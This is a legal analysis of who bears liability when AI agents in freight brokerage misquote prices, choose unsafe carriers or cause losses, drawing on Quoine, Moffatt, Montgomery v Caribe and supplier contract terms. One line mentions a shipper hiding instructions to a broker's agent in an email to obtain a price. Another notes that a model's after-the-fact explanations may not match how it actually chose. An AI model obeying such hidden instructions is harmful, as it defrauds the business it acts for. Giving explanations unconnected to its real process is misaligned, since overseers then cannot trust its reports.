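Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed most of the exchange's buy and sell orders, which left few orders on the market. B2C2, a trading firm, had given its own software a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, to use when it had too little market data. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades for ether worth about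 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Four of the five judges on the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the trades were valid and that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing them. First, they found no mistake about a term of the trades. Both programs had worked as designed, and the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would function properly. The court compared this with an English dispute over demurrage, the charge for delaying a ship. One company had settled its claim for too little because its employee thought the ship had finished unloading on October 13 instead of October 24. The other side noticed the error and said nothing, but the settlement stood because the date was not one of its terms.

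Second, B2C2 did not know of the mistake. Since the software had no knowledge, the judges looked at what its programmer knew. They asked whether he had set the price knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. The judges would also have counted anything he or another person running the software learned before the trades, but nobody at B2C2 knew about the fault until afterwards.

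In his dissent, Jonathan Mance proposed asking what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. B2C2's programmer had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he would have allowed Quoine to reverse the trades.

The freight broker has a better case than the result in *Quoine* suggests. The agent quoted $1,240, which was not the price the broker's engine had calculated, so the mistake is about a term of the contract. The judgment discusses *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, a 1939 English case in which a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound instead of per piece. The seller was not bound, because earlier negotiations and the custom of the trade showed that the buyer could not reasonably have believed the offer. A shipper that receives a quote for $1,240 after months of paying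 about $2,100 is in a similar position to that buyer.

If the shipper's software accepts the quote, the result under the majority's approach depends on how the shipper set up the software. Telling it to take the cheapest quote from an approved broker is ordinary purchasing, but telling it to accept anything 40% below the market before the broker notices would be good evidence that the shipper meant to exploit mistakes. Mance's test would help the broker even if nobody at the shipper had thought about mistakes, but $1,240 is a much less obvious error than a price 250 times the market rate.

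The case is a limited guide to freight in the United States. It applies Singapore law, which is stricter than the Restatement. Under it, the mistaken party must show that the other side actually knew of the mistake, or that it should have known and also behaved unconscionably. The majority also confined its reasoning to deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. A language model may not, and its "programmer" could be the AI company, the supplier that built the agent or the employee who wrote the instructions. The most sensible choice is probably the employee who decided what the agent could accept.

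### Can the broker say the agent exceeded its authority?

Suppose the broker had told the agent never to quote less than $1,800 on this lane. The broker might argue that the agent had no authority to quote $1,240. Under a rule called apparent authority, a similar argument fails for human employees when the employer has given customers reason to believe that the employee can make the deal. A customer who deals with a firm's sales desk doesn't have to ask about the firm's private limits.

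Software is not a legal person, so it can't be an agent in this sense, but section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treats an action by a firm's electronic agent as the firm's own. A limit that the shipper didn't know about would be a weak defence for the broker, whether a court treated the software as a tool or like an employee. The limit would still be useful evidence that the broker never intended to quote $1,240.

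But if every email states that an employee must confirm any price below $1,800, the shipper knows about the limit and can't reasonably treat $1,240 as final. A shipper also shouldn't be able to rely on a price that it obtained by hiding instructions to the agent in its email.

Air Canada tried something like the authority argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could book a flight and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the website stated that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused a refund.

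The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page over another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the fare Moffatt had paid and the reduced fare.

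A shipper could cite the case against a broker that denied responsibility for its agent, but the case doesn't show that the broker must honour the $1,240. As Business Law Today notes, it isn't a court decision. Moffatt was a consumer, the airline didn't produce the contract terms it relied on, and he won because of a negligent misstatement, not because the chatbot had made a contract. A claim for negligent misstatement requires reasonable reliance, which is harder for a professional buyer of transport to show.

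Damages for a misstatement might also be smaller than damages for breach of contract. Suppose the shipper turned down a rival's price of $2,100 because of the $1,240 quote and then had to pay $2,250. The misstatement cost it $150, whereas enforcing the quote as a contract would be worth $1,010.

A Chinese court reached a different result in a case about a chatbot that gave a user false information about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that AI "lacks civil subject status", according to Beijing Review (2026), and City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay* reports that the court did not treat the promise as a binding offer. This was a first-instance judgment, and the developer had never set out to promise compensation, whereas a freight broker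 uses its agent to send customers prices they can accept.

In August 2026 a US federal appeals court also described an AI agent as a tool. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI assistant can shop on Amazon's website through a customer's browser. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", according to Ballard Spahr (2026), and concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was using Amazon's computers. That fits the idea that an agent's actions belong to whoever uses it, but the case was about an anti-hacking law, not contracts, and depended on how Perplexity had built its software. The court also wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026).

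### The UN's model law

The UN's trade-law commission has published the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, written for contracts made by software (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no force until a country enacts it. Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree whose act an automated system's output counts as. If they haven't, it counts as the act of the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. A broker that rents its agent from a supplier would normally count as the user, though it may have a separate claim against the supplier.

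Article 8, which is optional, comes closest to the $1,240 problem. It prevents the shipper from relying on the quote if two conditions are met:

- The broker could not reasonably have expected the agent to send it.
- The shipper knew, or should have known, that the broker did not expect it.

This covers both deterministic software and AI systems whose output varies. It is closer to Mance's test than to the majority's in *Quoine*, because it depends on what a reasonable person would have known and does not require the shipper to have planned to exploit a mistake.

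The first condition could work against a broker that tests its agent carefully. If the tests show that the agent swaps digits in one quote out of 10,000, the shipper can argue that the broker should have expected the error. UNCITRAL lists information about how the system works among the factors that may be relevant. But a broker can know that some quotes will be wrong without expecting this one, and brokers shouldn't be penalized for testing their agents. The drafters had in mind results that the party would have rejected, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms, and a $1,240 quote fits that description.

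Article 8 is optional because some people involved in the drafting thought that existing contract law could handle such cases and that a special rule might interfere with it. The parties can also agree to a different rule.

### Terms that change the answer

An expiry time limits how long a shipper can accept a wrong price. If the quote lapses at noon, a shipper that replies at 2 p.m. is making a new offer, which the broker can decline. But an expiry time doesn't protect the broker from a shipper that accepts within a minute.

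The broker can normally withdraw an offer before the shipper accepts it, unless the broker has made a binding promise to keep the offer open. Under section 15 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an email arrives when it enters the recipient's system, even if nobody has read it. If the broker's withdrawal arrives at 10:06 and the shipper writes "Book it" at 10:10, the broker has a strong argument that the offer was no longer open. A monitoring tool that detects a bad quote should therefore send a withdrawal immediately and also alert an employee.

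A correction clause gives the broker a right to correct a mistaken price after acceptance. A useful one defines a mistake by comparing the price with a figure both sides can check. For example, the broker might have two hours after acceptance to correct any price more than 20% below an agreed benchmark, and the shipper could then accept the new price or cancel for free. With a benchmark of $2,140, the clause would apply to prices below $1,712. The broker could correct a price of $1,240, but the shipper could still rely on an ordinary bargain such as $1,940. A fair clause would also let the shipper correct a price that was far too high.

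The clause has to be part of the contract. Quoine had posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but its main agreement described completed orders as "irreversible". The court found no term that allowed it to cancel. Under English law, a seller has to do enough to bring its terms to the buyer's attention before the contract is formed, according to Cripps' *Artificial acceptance* (2026). A broker would do best to put the clause in its standing agreement with the shipper and repeat it in each quote. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for businesses that contract through software, though the European Law Institute had not approved them as of May.

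The broker could instead make every quote conditional on a written confirmation. No contract would then exist until the broker sent the confirmation, so it would have another chance to check the price against the engine's output. If the agent copies $1,240 into the confirmation, that strengthens the shipper's case. If a contract already exists when a confirmation for $2,140 arrives, the broker can't raise the price on its own, but a shipper that sees the new figure and hands over the freight without objecting may have accepted it.

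The broker's rate confirmation to the carrier is part of a separate contract. If the broker has already promised a carrier $1,950, getting out of the $1,240 price it agreed with the shipper doesn't release it from that promise. The broker may have to find the carrier another load or pay it for the cancellation, so the best time to compare the sell rate with the buy rate is before hiring the truck.

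## Who answers when an agent chooses an unsafe carrier?

A mispriced load usually costs the broker or the shipper a few hundred dollars, but a badly chosen truck can kill somebody who has no contract with either of them. The victims or their families can sue the driver and the carrier. Whether they could also sue the broker depended on where they brought the case, until the U.S. Supreme Court settled the question in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* on May 14, 2026. That case concerned a crash that happened years before brokers had AI agents.

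### A crash in Illinois

Shawn Montgomery had stopped his tractor-trailer at the side of an Illinois highway when another truck veered off course and hit it. He lost a leg and suffered other permanent injuries. The other driver, Yosniel Varela-Mojena, was hauling plastic pots for Caribe Transport II, a carrier that C.H. Robinson had hired. Yahoo Finance's *C.H. Robinson makes its legal written case before SCOTUS on broker liability* dates the crash to December 2017 and reports that federal records list only one truck for Caribe.

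Montgomery's case against C.H. Robinson relied on Caribe's safety rating. He said the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, had rated Caribe Conditional, the middle of three grades. The agency had allegedly found deficiencies in Caribe's driver qualifications, driver working hours, maintenance and crash rate. He argued that C.H. Robinson knew or should have known that such a carrier was reasonably likely to cause crashes.

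He made two claims against the broker. The first was vicarious liability, under which an employer is responsible for an employee's carelessness even if the employer did nothing wrong. It failed because Caribe was an independent contractor and its agreement with C.H. Robinson gave it exclusive control over its staff, according to Oyez's case summary, *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC*. The second was negligent hiring, the claim that the broker itself failed to take reasonable care in choosing the carrier. The lower courts rejected it without deciding whether C.H. Robinson had been careless, because they held that federal law barred the claim.

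### What the Supreme Court decided

The 1994 federal law that limits state regulation of freight preempts, or overrides, any state law "related to a price, route, or service" of a trucking company. Congress extended this preemption to brokers in 1995. An exception preserves "the safety regulatory authority of a State with respect to motor vehicles". Brokers argued that choosing a carrier is one of their services, and that the exception doesn't cover firms that own no trucks.

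Federal appeals courts disagreed about the exception. The Ninth Circuit let negligent-hiring claims against brokers go ahead in 2020, and the Sixth did the same in 2025, but the Seventh and Eleventh ruled for brokers in 2023. Montgomery had sued in Illinois, which is in the Seventh Circuit, so he lost at trial level and on appeal.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for a unanimous Court, decided the case on the exception. Both sides accepted that states regulate safety partly through ordinary negligence law, so they disagreed only about the phrase "with respect to motor vehicles". Barrett read "with respect to" as "concerns", and reasoned that a duty to choose a carrier carefully concerns the trucks that will carry the goods. The Court didn't need to decide whether the general rule covered negligent hiring, so it assumed that it did.

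C.H. Robinson, backed by the federal government, objected that this reading would make the exception so broad that little of the rule would remain. Barrett replied that the exception covers only claims about vehicle safety, so a state still can't regulate how much a carrier charges. The company also pointed to a separate provision that blocks state regulation of brokers on trips within one state and has no safety exception. Barrett conceded that it was not obvious why Congress would protect brokers on local trips but not on interstate ones, but wrote that leaving this unexplained was better than rewriting the statute.

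Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in a concurrence that Justice Samuel Alito joined, wrote that everyone agreed the Act still blocks suits over trips within one state. If so, a broker could face a negligent-hiring claim over the load from Kansas City to Philadelphia but not over one from Pittsburgh to Philadelphia. A broker would still be unwise to give its agent looser safety rules for in-state loads, because the trucks are just as dangerous and Congress could allow such suits at any time.

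Kavanaugh thought the case was closer than Barrett's opinion suggests. Congress requires carriers to have liability insurance but not brokers, which is some evidence that it didn't expect people to sue brokers. But he was persuaded because the 1994 law removed economic regulation and left safety regulation mostly alone. Federal rules make a broker use a registered carrier but otherwise set no safety standard for its choice, and he doubted that Congress had wanted to remove the only other check. He said brokers who act reasonably and hire reputable carriers should be able to defend themselves, although lawsuits and insurance may cost them a lot even when they win.

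The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether C.H. Robinson was negligent or define reasonable care, and neither opinion mentions AI. In June the Court formally returned the case to the Seventh Circuit.

### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose a broker's agent offers the Philadelphia load to Carrier B, which is busy, and then books Carrier A, the cheapest and least safe of the three in the earlier example, for $1,700. Carrier A has a Conditional rating and repeated violations for letting drivers work too many hours. No employee sees the booking. In Ohio the driver falls asleep and hits a line of stopped cars. An injured motorist generally has to prove a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, causation and harm, though the details vary by state.

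The duty of care is the easiest part to establish. Justice Barrett cited section 411 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (American Law Institute, *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Torts 2d*, 2026). That section requires a firm to take reasonable care when it hires a contractor for work that carries a risk of physical harm, such as driving a loaded truck across several states. The broker itself owes this duty, even when it uses software to choose the carrier.

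The motorist would usually try to show a lack of reasonable care by arguing that the broker chose a company that it "knew, or should have known, had inadequate safety practices" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Because "should have known" is enough, it hardly matters that software can't know anything in the legal sense. Anybody can look up Carrier A's Conditional rating in seconds. The claim would be much harder to prove if Carrier A were one of the 94% of carriers with no rating.

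Some judges and many economists think about carelessness using a formula from a 1947 decision by Judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < probability of the accident × size of the loss

C.H. Robinson reports one serious accident claim for every 500 million miles, according to Overdrive's *C.H. Robinson hammered in $604M watershed broker liability case*. At that rate, a 1,120-mile trip has about a one in 446,000 chance of a serious crash. Suppose Carrier A is three times as dangerous as average, Carrier B has an average safety record, and a serious crash causes $10 million of harm. Hiring A instead of B then adds about $45 of expected harm. Under the formula, the broker would not have to hire B if it cost $150 more, but would if it cost only $30 more.

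Jurors are unlikely to reason this way, because they will hear about an injured family and a broker that saved $150. The scoring system also records the trade-off. Each safety point in the earlier example was worth $3.75, and an employee who picked the cheaper truck would have left no such figure. A fixed safety minimum is therefore easier to defend in court.

Causation is often the hardest thing to prove. The motorist has to show that a careful broker would have hired another carrier, and that the carrier's failings were closely enough connected to the crash. Violations for long hours would be connected to a crash in which the driver fell asleep, but would have little to do with one in which a car swerved into the truck's path. In a Texas case against the carrier Werner, a jury awarded more than $100 million, but the state's highest court threw the case out, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.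 It found that the sole proximate cause was that the victims' pickup suddenly moved into oncoming traffic.

Similarly, the motorist could blame the crash on the lack of human review only if a reviewer would have stopped the booking. If the broker's reviewers usually approved bookings without reading them, or their screen didn't show safety ratings, the motorist would do better to challenge the rule that allowed the booking with Carrier A.

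Nobody is likely to dispute that a serious crash caused harm, but only safety-related claims survive (Crowell & Moring, 2026). In *Aspen American Insurance v. Landstar Ranger*, one of the cases behind the appeals courts' disagreement, a thief posed as an approved carrier and took the goods. If an agent's booking led to a theft like this, the shipper would have to convince a court that cargo theft concerns the safety of motor vehicles, and the broker would have a good argument that it doesn't.

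### Which decision would a court examine?

The broker is the defendant in every version of this claim, but an automated booking depends on several earlier decisions by the broker's managers and engineers, and the motorist can challenge any of them.

| Decision | Possible criticism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the rules | A low price can outweigh a poor safety score | Scoring weights and minimum standards |
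| Choosing the data | The system checks the rating but not recent violations | List of data sources and update times |
| Delegating to the agent | The broker let it book alone without testing its choices | Test results and earlier errors |
| Making the booking | The system held a warning about this carrier and booked it anyway | The log for this load |

Delegating the choice of carrier to an agent is probably the weakest basis for a negligence claim by itself, because reasonable care doesn't necessarily require a person to make each choice. Kavanaugh quoted Montgomery's own lawyer, who said a broker would have no problem "if it's asking the hard questions of the carrier". An agent can ask those questions on every load, though somebody still has to decide how it should respond to a bad answer. Delegating without first testing the agent would be much harder to defend.

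An agent's booking is harder to examine than an employee's because nobody can testify about the reasons for it. A language model's later explanation of its choice may be plausible but have little to do with how the system ranked the carriers. A court would have to rely on the log and on the people who set up the system, much as the majority in *Quoine* looked at what the programmer knew.

The case against the rules and the data is stronger because they affect so many loads. If the agent books carriers as dangerous as A on 50,000 similar trips a year, the broker should expect about one serious crash every three years, compared with one every nine years with average carriers. Whoever approved the rule could have predicted that a crash like the one in Ohio would eventually happen, even though nobody could have predicted that particular crash.

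### The $604 million verdict

A Dallas jury has already heard an argument about a broker's choice of data. In July 2026, it awarded $604 million against the broker C.H. Robinson, the carrier Lupus Superior and the carrier's driver. On March 25, 2021, the driver was taking beverages from Florida to Texas when he drove into stopped traffic on a Mississippi interstate. The pileup killed three people in other vehicles and injured two. FleetOwner's *C.H. Robinson loses in $604 million nuclear verdict* reports that he had driven four hours off his route that morning, falsified his logbook to hide the detour and later told Lupus Superior that he was sick.

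The plaintiffs argued that C.H. Robinson had checked the carrier's safety rating but had not monitored its scores in the Safety Measurement System, which FMCSA uses to decide which carriers to investigate. Their expert said Lupus Superior had exceeded the agency's thresholds for unsafe driving and working hours every month of the preceding year.

In its defence, C.H. Robinson (2026) says the carrier, Lupus Superior, had held a Satisfactory rating, the highest available, since 2014 and kept it after a federal review of the crash. The carrier had also delivered nearly 270 loads for the company's customers. The head of the Transportation Intermediaries Association, the brokers' trade group, said jurors had seen data about the carrier that brokers can't get. Overdrive reported that Lupus Superior was on an FMCSA list of high-risk carriers that the agency does not publish.

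It is hard to say what a broker should have known about the scores. A 2015 federal law, the FAST Act, removed freight carriers' percentile scores from the public website but left the underlying inspection and crash records there, so a broker with good software could have estimated the scores. In an earlier case, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued in a brief that the federal system was designed for law enforcement and that flaws in its data made it unsuitable for comparing carriers. Their concern is reasonable for small carriers, whose violation rates can jump after a single inspection. But a large broker could respond to a high score without banning the carrier, by having its agent hold the booking and ask what the carrier has done about the violations.

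Reports conflict on how the jury divided the blame. Lockridge (2026), in *$604 Million Verdict Tests Broker Liability After Supreme Court Ruling*, reports that C.H. Robinson received the largest share, while Korczak (2026), in *C.H. Robinson Hit With $604M Verdict After Jury Finds Broker Liability*, puts its fault at 23%. If the jury split all the blame among three defendants, the largest share must be at least a third. The 23% may cover only the broker's own negligence, with the driver's share added to it, because C.H. Robinson says the jury treated the driver as its employee. FleetOwner expects the company to pay only a small part of a much reduced sum.

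If the jury did treat the driver as C.H. Robinson's employee, the verdict is a poor guide to how a jury would decide a claim of negligent hiring alone. The plaintiffs also contended that the driver had told C.H. Robinson he was too sick to continue and that the company let him drive on. C.H. Robinson denies that the driver contacted it. It says the carrier reported that he had stopped, so it rescheduled the delivery for four days later, and that he kept driving without its knowledge. Jurors who believed the plaintiffs about this may have judged the company more harshly on the safety data.

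*Montgomery* may not have affected the verdict much either. FleetOwner's reporter understood that courts in that region already allowed negligent-hiring claims against brokers. A Dallas County judge confirmed the verdict in October, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*, and C.H. Robinson is appealing, so a higher court may still reduce the award or overturn the verdict.

### Would automated screening help the broker?

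Neither *Montgomery* nor the Dallas case judged an AI agent's choice of carrier. Both crashes happened before C.H. Robinson announced its quoting agent in 2024, and the published accounts of the Dallas trial describe which data the company checked but not whether a person or a program checked it. Lawyers on either side could therefore use these cases only by analogy.

A broker could argue that its software is more careful than any employee because it applies the same standard to every load and keeps a record. Kavanaugh's concurrence gives this argument some support, since a sensible policy that the broker follows is good evidence that it acted reasonably. Crowell & Moring advises brokers to document their vetting, and an agent that logs every check does this automatically.

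The log can also be the claimant's best evidence. Suppose it shows that the system received warnings about drivers' hours at 400 carriers last year and the agent booked 380 of those carriers anyway. That many bookings look more like a policy than like one employee's mistake. The claimant could use the pattern to show what the broker should have known and, in some states, to ask for punitive damages. A jury may also judge a broker more harshly for ignoring a data feed it paid for than for never buying one.

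A broker may also take a legal risk by not buying screening software. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Tug owners did not generally supply radios, but Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. If good screening software becomes cheap, a small broker that checks only a carrier's registration could face the same argument.

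Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and similar rules in most states, a claimant generally can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove negligence. Managers at a brokerage should therefore be less afraid to fix an agent as soon as they find a problem.

Companies that sell screening tools have an interest in making the legal duty sound demanding. Motive, which sells software to trucking fleets, correctly explains that the ruling created no new federal requirement. But it also writes that the industry has defined vetting "the wrong way for decades" and that the Court's opinion requires brokers to exercise ordinary care. The Court held only that federal law doesn't block these claims. The duty comes from state law, and the opinion doesn't require brokers to buy continuous monitoring or any other product.

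Agents that talk to drivers create another risk. If a driver says during a routine tracking call that he feels ill but will try to make the delivery, and the agent logs only a new arrival time, the broker may have a recording of a safety warning it did not act on. In Dallas, the two sides disagreed about what the driver had told the broker, but a call handled by an agent would probably leave a transcript. A broker should program the agent to pass any mention of illness, tiredness or a faulty truck to an employee immediately.

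That employee then has to decide how far to intervene. Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026) describes a "tightrope" between overseeing carriers properly and controlling their operations. A broker that orders a driver to stop, chooses his route and sets his rest breaks starts to look like his employer, which could support the kind of vicarious-liability claim that Montgomery lost. An agent that phones drivers every hour with instructions would produce a lot of evidence of control. It is probably safer to tell the carrier about the problem and refuse to let the load continue until the carrier has dealt with it.

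### Proposals for a national standard

Brokers would prefer a rule they can program. In June 2026, their trade group petitioned FMCSA to set a federal carrier selection standard and publish a list of high-risk carriers, according to Overdrive. A petition only asks the agency to start making a rule. C.H. Robinson also wants Congress to create a national standard, and Steptoe & Johnson's *Is Congress the Next Stop for Freight Brokers* considers that option, which Kavanaugh mentioned in his concurrence.

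An agent could apply a clear standard consistently, but choosing a good one is difficult. Requiring a Satisfactory rating would rule out nearly all carriers, while banning carriers with the lower ratings would rule out very few. Neither rule would have excluded Lupus Superior, though the high-risk list might have.

The effect would also depend on how far meeting the standard protected a broker from lawsuits. A fully protected broker would have little reason to look further, and its agent could ignore a new warning about a carrier that still qualified. If the standard gave no protection, juries would still decide what else a careful broker should have done. The best compromise is probably to protect brokers that meet the standard unless their own systems held a specific warning about the carrier.

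Carriers should expect more vetting and tougher standards, according to *Impact of SCOTUS ruling on broker liability* (Abbott, 2026). C.H. Robinson cites research that up to 20% of carriers may lose work because of uncertainty about what counts as safe, though its own new rules affected less than 1% of its truckload volume. Both figures could be right, since the excluded carriers may be small and other brokers may be stricter, but the company is campaigning for a national standard and has a reason to emphasize the 20% figure.

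After the ruling, Barnes & Thornburg expects shippers to demand minimum safety ratings, audit rights and promises of compensation in their contracts with brokers. Some shippers had begun to rely on the preemption defence themselves, according to Advocate's *After Montgomery*. But Claims Journal's *Montgomery v. Caribe Increases Litigation Activity, Not Shipper Exposure* (2026) argues that the decision will bring more lawsuits without making shippers more liable. A shipper with audit rights could start by asking for the agent's minimum safety standard, its data sources and every recent booking that went ahead despite a warning.

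## How is the loss divided among the logistics firm, its software supplier and insurers?

When an AI agent makes an expensive mistake, the logistics firm that uses it usually has to compensate the customer or the injured person first. It can then try to recover the money from its software supplier or an insurer. It may not get much back, because suppliers limit what they will pay and some insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies.

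HFW's *Legal Liability for AI-Driven Decisions* (2025), a law firm's guide, bases this order on cases such as *Moffatt*, which held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot, and a 1972 American decision that held the insurer State Farm responsible for its computer. US export officials similarly say that freight forwarders can be liable for violations even when they relied on instructions from the firms that hired them, according to Lindic and Jaroslawski's *Broker Transparency* (2026). Blaming the software would probably not protect a forwarder whose AI agent enters the wrong export code.

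Someone outside the software contract may sometimes be able to sue the supplier directly. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes a 2024 ruling that let a discrimination case go ahead against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers. A motorist injured by an unsafe truck might try the same argument against the supplier whose AI agent chose the truck. A liability limit in the supplier's contract with the broker wouldn't bind the motorist, who never signed it.

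### What the supplier's contract covers

A liability cap sets the most that the supplier will pay for a loss. Foley & Lardner says the standard cap is the fees paid, which are often just a year's subscription. Many contracts also exclude consequential loss, which roughly means knock-on harm such as lost production. An indemnity, by contrast, is a promise to cover somebody else's loss, usually one that results from a third party's claim.

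The *Terms of Service* of Upfleet, which supplies AI agents, cap its liability at the previous 12 months' payments and exclude consequential loss. They also make the customer responsible for reviewing what the agents do, even if it bought them to avoid reviewing every decision. Customers may accept such terms without much thought, possibly before any lawyer has read them. HappyRobot's *License Agreement*, for example, can take effect when a customer accepts it online or starts using the platform.

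Suppose a forwarder pays $120,000 a year for an AI agent that monitors a manufacturer's ocean shipments. The tracking data stops updating, and the agent classifies a shipment of parts as late. It books $400,000 of air freight for replacements, but the original parts arrive on time. The manufacturer refuses to pay for the flights, and the forwarder still owes the airline.

| Contract terms and facts | Supplier pays | Forwarder bears |
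|---|---|---|
| The cap is the $120,000 annual fee | $120,000 | $280,000 |
| The cap is the fees already paid, three months into the contract | $30,000 | $370,000 |
| The supplier is responsible for only 20% of the loss | $80,000 | $320,000 |
| The consequential-loss exclusion covers the freight charges | $0 | $400,000 |
| The cap is three times the annual fee | $360,000 | $40,000 |

Foley & Lardner warns that a clause excluding consequential loss may prevent recovery of expedited freight costs. The forwarder would argue that unnecessary freight is the most direct loss a freight-buying agent can cause. The forwarder would be safer if the contract listed freight charges as a recoverable loss.

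Even the full $120,000 may not be worth suing for. If the forwarder has a 50% chance of winning and will spend $50,000 on lawyers either way, its expected gain is only $10,000. Many forwarders would settle for a discount on next year's fee.

Logistics firms also limit what they owe their own customers. Armstrong Transport's *Brokerage Terms and Conditions* exclude consequential damages for both sides and cap the broker's total liability. If an agent's mistake delays a part and stops a factory, the manufacturer may bear most of the cost, even though it had no say in choosing the agent.

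### Building the agent in-house

A firm that built its own agent has no agent supplier to sue. C.H. Robinson built its agents on Microsoft's AI services, so it might have a claim if those services failed, but not if its own instructions or settings caused the mistake. In the air-freight example, it would probably bear the whole $400,000.

That would be about 0.2% of C.H. Robinson's net profit in the third quarter of 2026. FreightWaves' representative mid-sized broker has a gross margin of about $3 million a year, so even the $280,000 left after a supplier's payment would take more than 9% of it. A small firm therefore needs its supplier's protection more than a large one does, but has less power to negotiate for it.

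A firm that builds its own agent can also investigate mistakes more easily, because it already holds most of the records and can change the software without anyone's permission. It may still have to ask the AI company whether the underlying model changed.

### Why suppliers want a cap

Suppose the supplier has 100 customers, each paying $120,000 a year. If two of them each lost $400,000 in a year, compensating them in full would cost $800,000, or $8,000 for each of the 100 customers. The supplier could cover that by raising its fee by about 7%.

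But a faulty update could reach all 100 customers on the same night. Their losses would total $40 million, more than three years of the supplier's revenue, and a bankrupt supplier couldn't compensate them in full. The supplier also doesn't choose the cargo, the agent's spending limit or the number of people on the night shift. If it promised to pay for every mistake, its customers would have less reason to set sensible limits.

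These are good reasons to have a cap, but not to set it at one year's fee, which has little to do with how much freight the agent can buy. A fairer contract might cap the supplier's liability at $400,000 for each incident, limit its total liability for any one faulty update and require it to carry insurance for both.

### Proving what caused the loss

Foley & Lardner gives four hypothetical examples of how an agent could cause a manufacturer to lose money. Two are the unnecessary air freight and the heat-damaged goods mentioned earlier. In the third, the agent reads duplicated or incorrect demand data and orders too much, so the manufacturer has to store or write off the excess and may face a dispute over cancelled orders. In the fourth, the agent relies on outdated supplier data and reduces safety stock, so production stops, deliveries are late and the manufacturer pays for premium freight.

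All these losses except the heat damage begin with bad data, so the supplier could argue that its model worked properly with the data it received.

In the air-freight example, suppose the ocean line had sent no data for nine hours and the supplier's model treated the gap as a delay. The forwarder had set the spending limit at $500,000, and its night supervisor never opened the alert. The ocean line, the supplier, the forwarder and the supervisor could each have prevented the loss, so each can blame the other three. Running the same data through the agent again may not settle the dispute, because its answer can vary. If it bought the flights in 30 of 100 runs, the parties would still have to argue about whether a 30% error rate breached the contract.

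HFW describes a similar problem, in which software schedules coal shipments so badly that ships leave partly empty. The firm using the software might have a contract claim against the developer, particularly if the contract set a performance standard. As of April 2025, HFW knew of no common-law court that had tested such a claim. A negligence claim would be harder, because the firm would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care.

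Sometimes the bad data comes from the government. Lindic and Jaroslawski report that an error in Motus, the federal regulator's registration system, left more than 1,200 carriers with the wrong authority status, and that it spread to the platforms brokers use to check carriers. One fleet owner said a mistaken 40-day suspension had cost her $23,000 in a month. An agent that rejected her trucks because of the suspension would have followed its rules correctly, so she might have no good claim against the broker or its software supplier.

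### Better contract terms

Foley & Lardner's proposed contract terms would settle some of these arguments in advance. The contract would set limits on the agent's authority, so a booking above them would be much easier to blame on the supplier. It would also state who checks the data and what happens when its quality falls below an agreed level. For example, the agent might have to stop buying air freight when no tracking data has arrived for two hours.

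If the manual override is unavailable, the contract would determine who pays for the resulting loss. Foley & Lardner also recommends a realistic liability cap, exceptions to the exclusion of consequential loss, an indemnity for third-party claims and suitable insurance.

A small forwarder may not be able to negotiate any of this, but it can limit the agent's spending. If the agent could spend only $100,000 on air freight before a person had to restart it, the loss in the example would be under the $120,000 cap.

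### Lost and damaged cargo

A 1906 federal law, the Carmack Amendment, makes carriers liable for most cargo damage on interstate truck journeys, even if no one proves they were careless. The shipper only has to show that the goods were in good condition at pickup, that they arrived damaged or never arrived, and the amount of the loss.

To avoid liability, the carrier must show that it was not negligent and that the damage resulted from one of five causes: an act of God, a public enemy, an act of the shipper, a public authority or the nature of the goods. The shipper and carrier can also agree to cap what the carrier pays.

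The law covers freight forwarders on domestic land routes but not brokers. In a 1988 decision, the federal regulator reasoned that brokers do not handle cargo and so don't face the same liability for losing or damaging it. Tokio Marine Houston Casualty Company, which insures freight brokers, quoted that decision in its Supreme Court brief in *Montgomery*. A broker can still take on responsibility by contract, and some courts have allowed negligence claims against brokers. If a broker presents itself as the carrier, a court may treat it as one.

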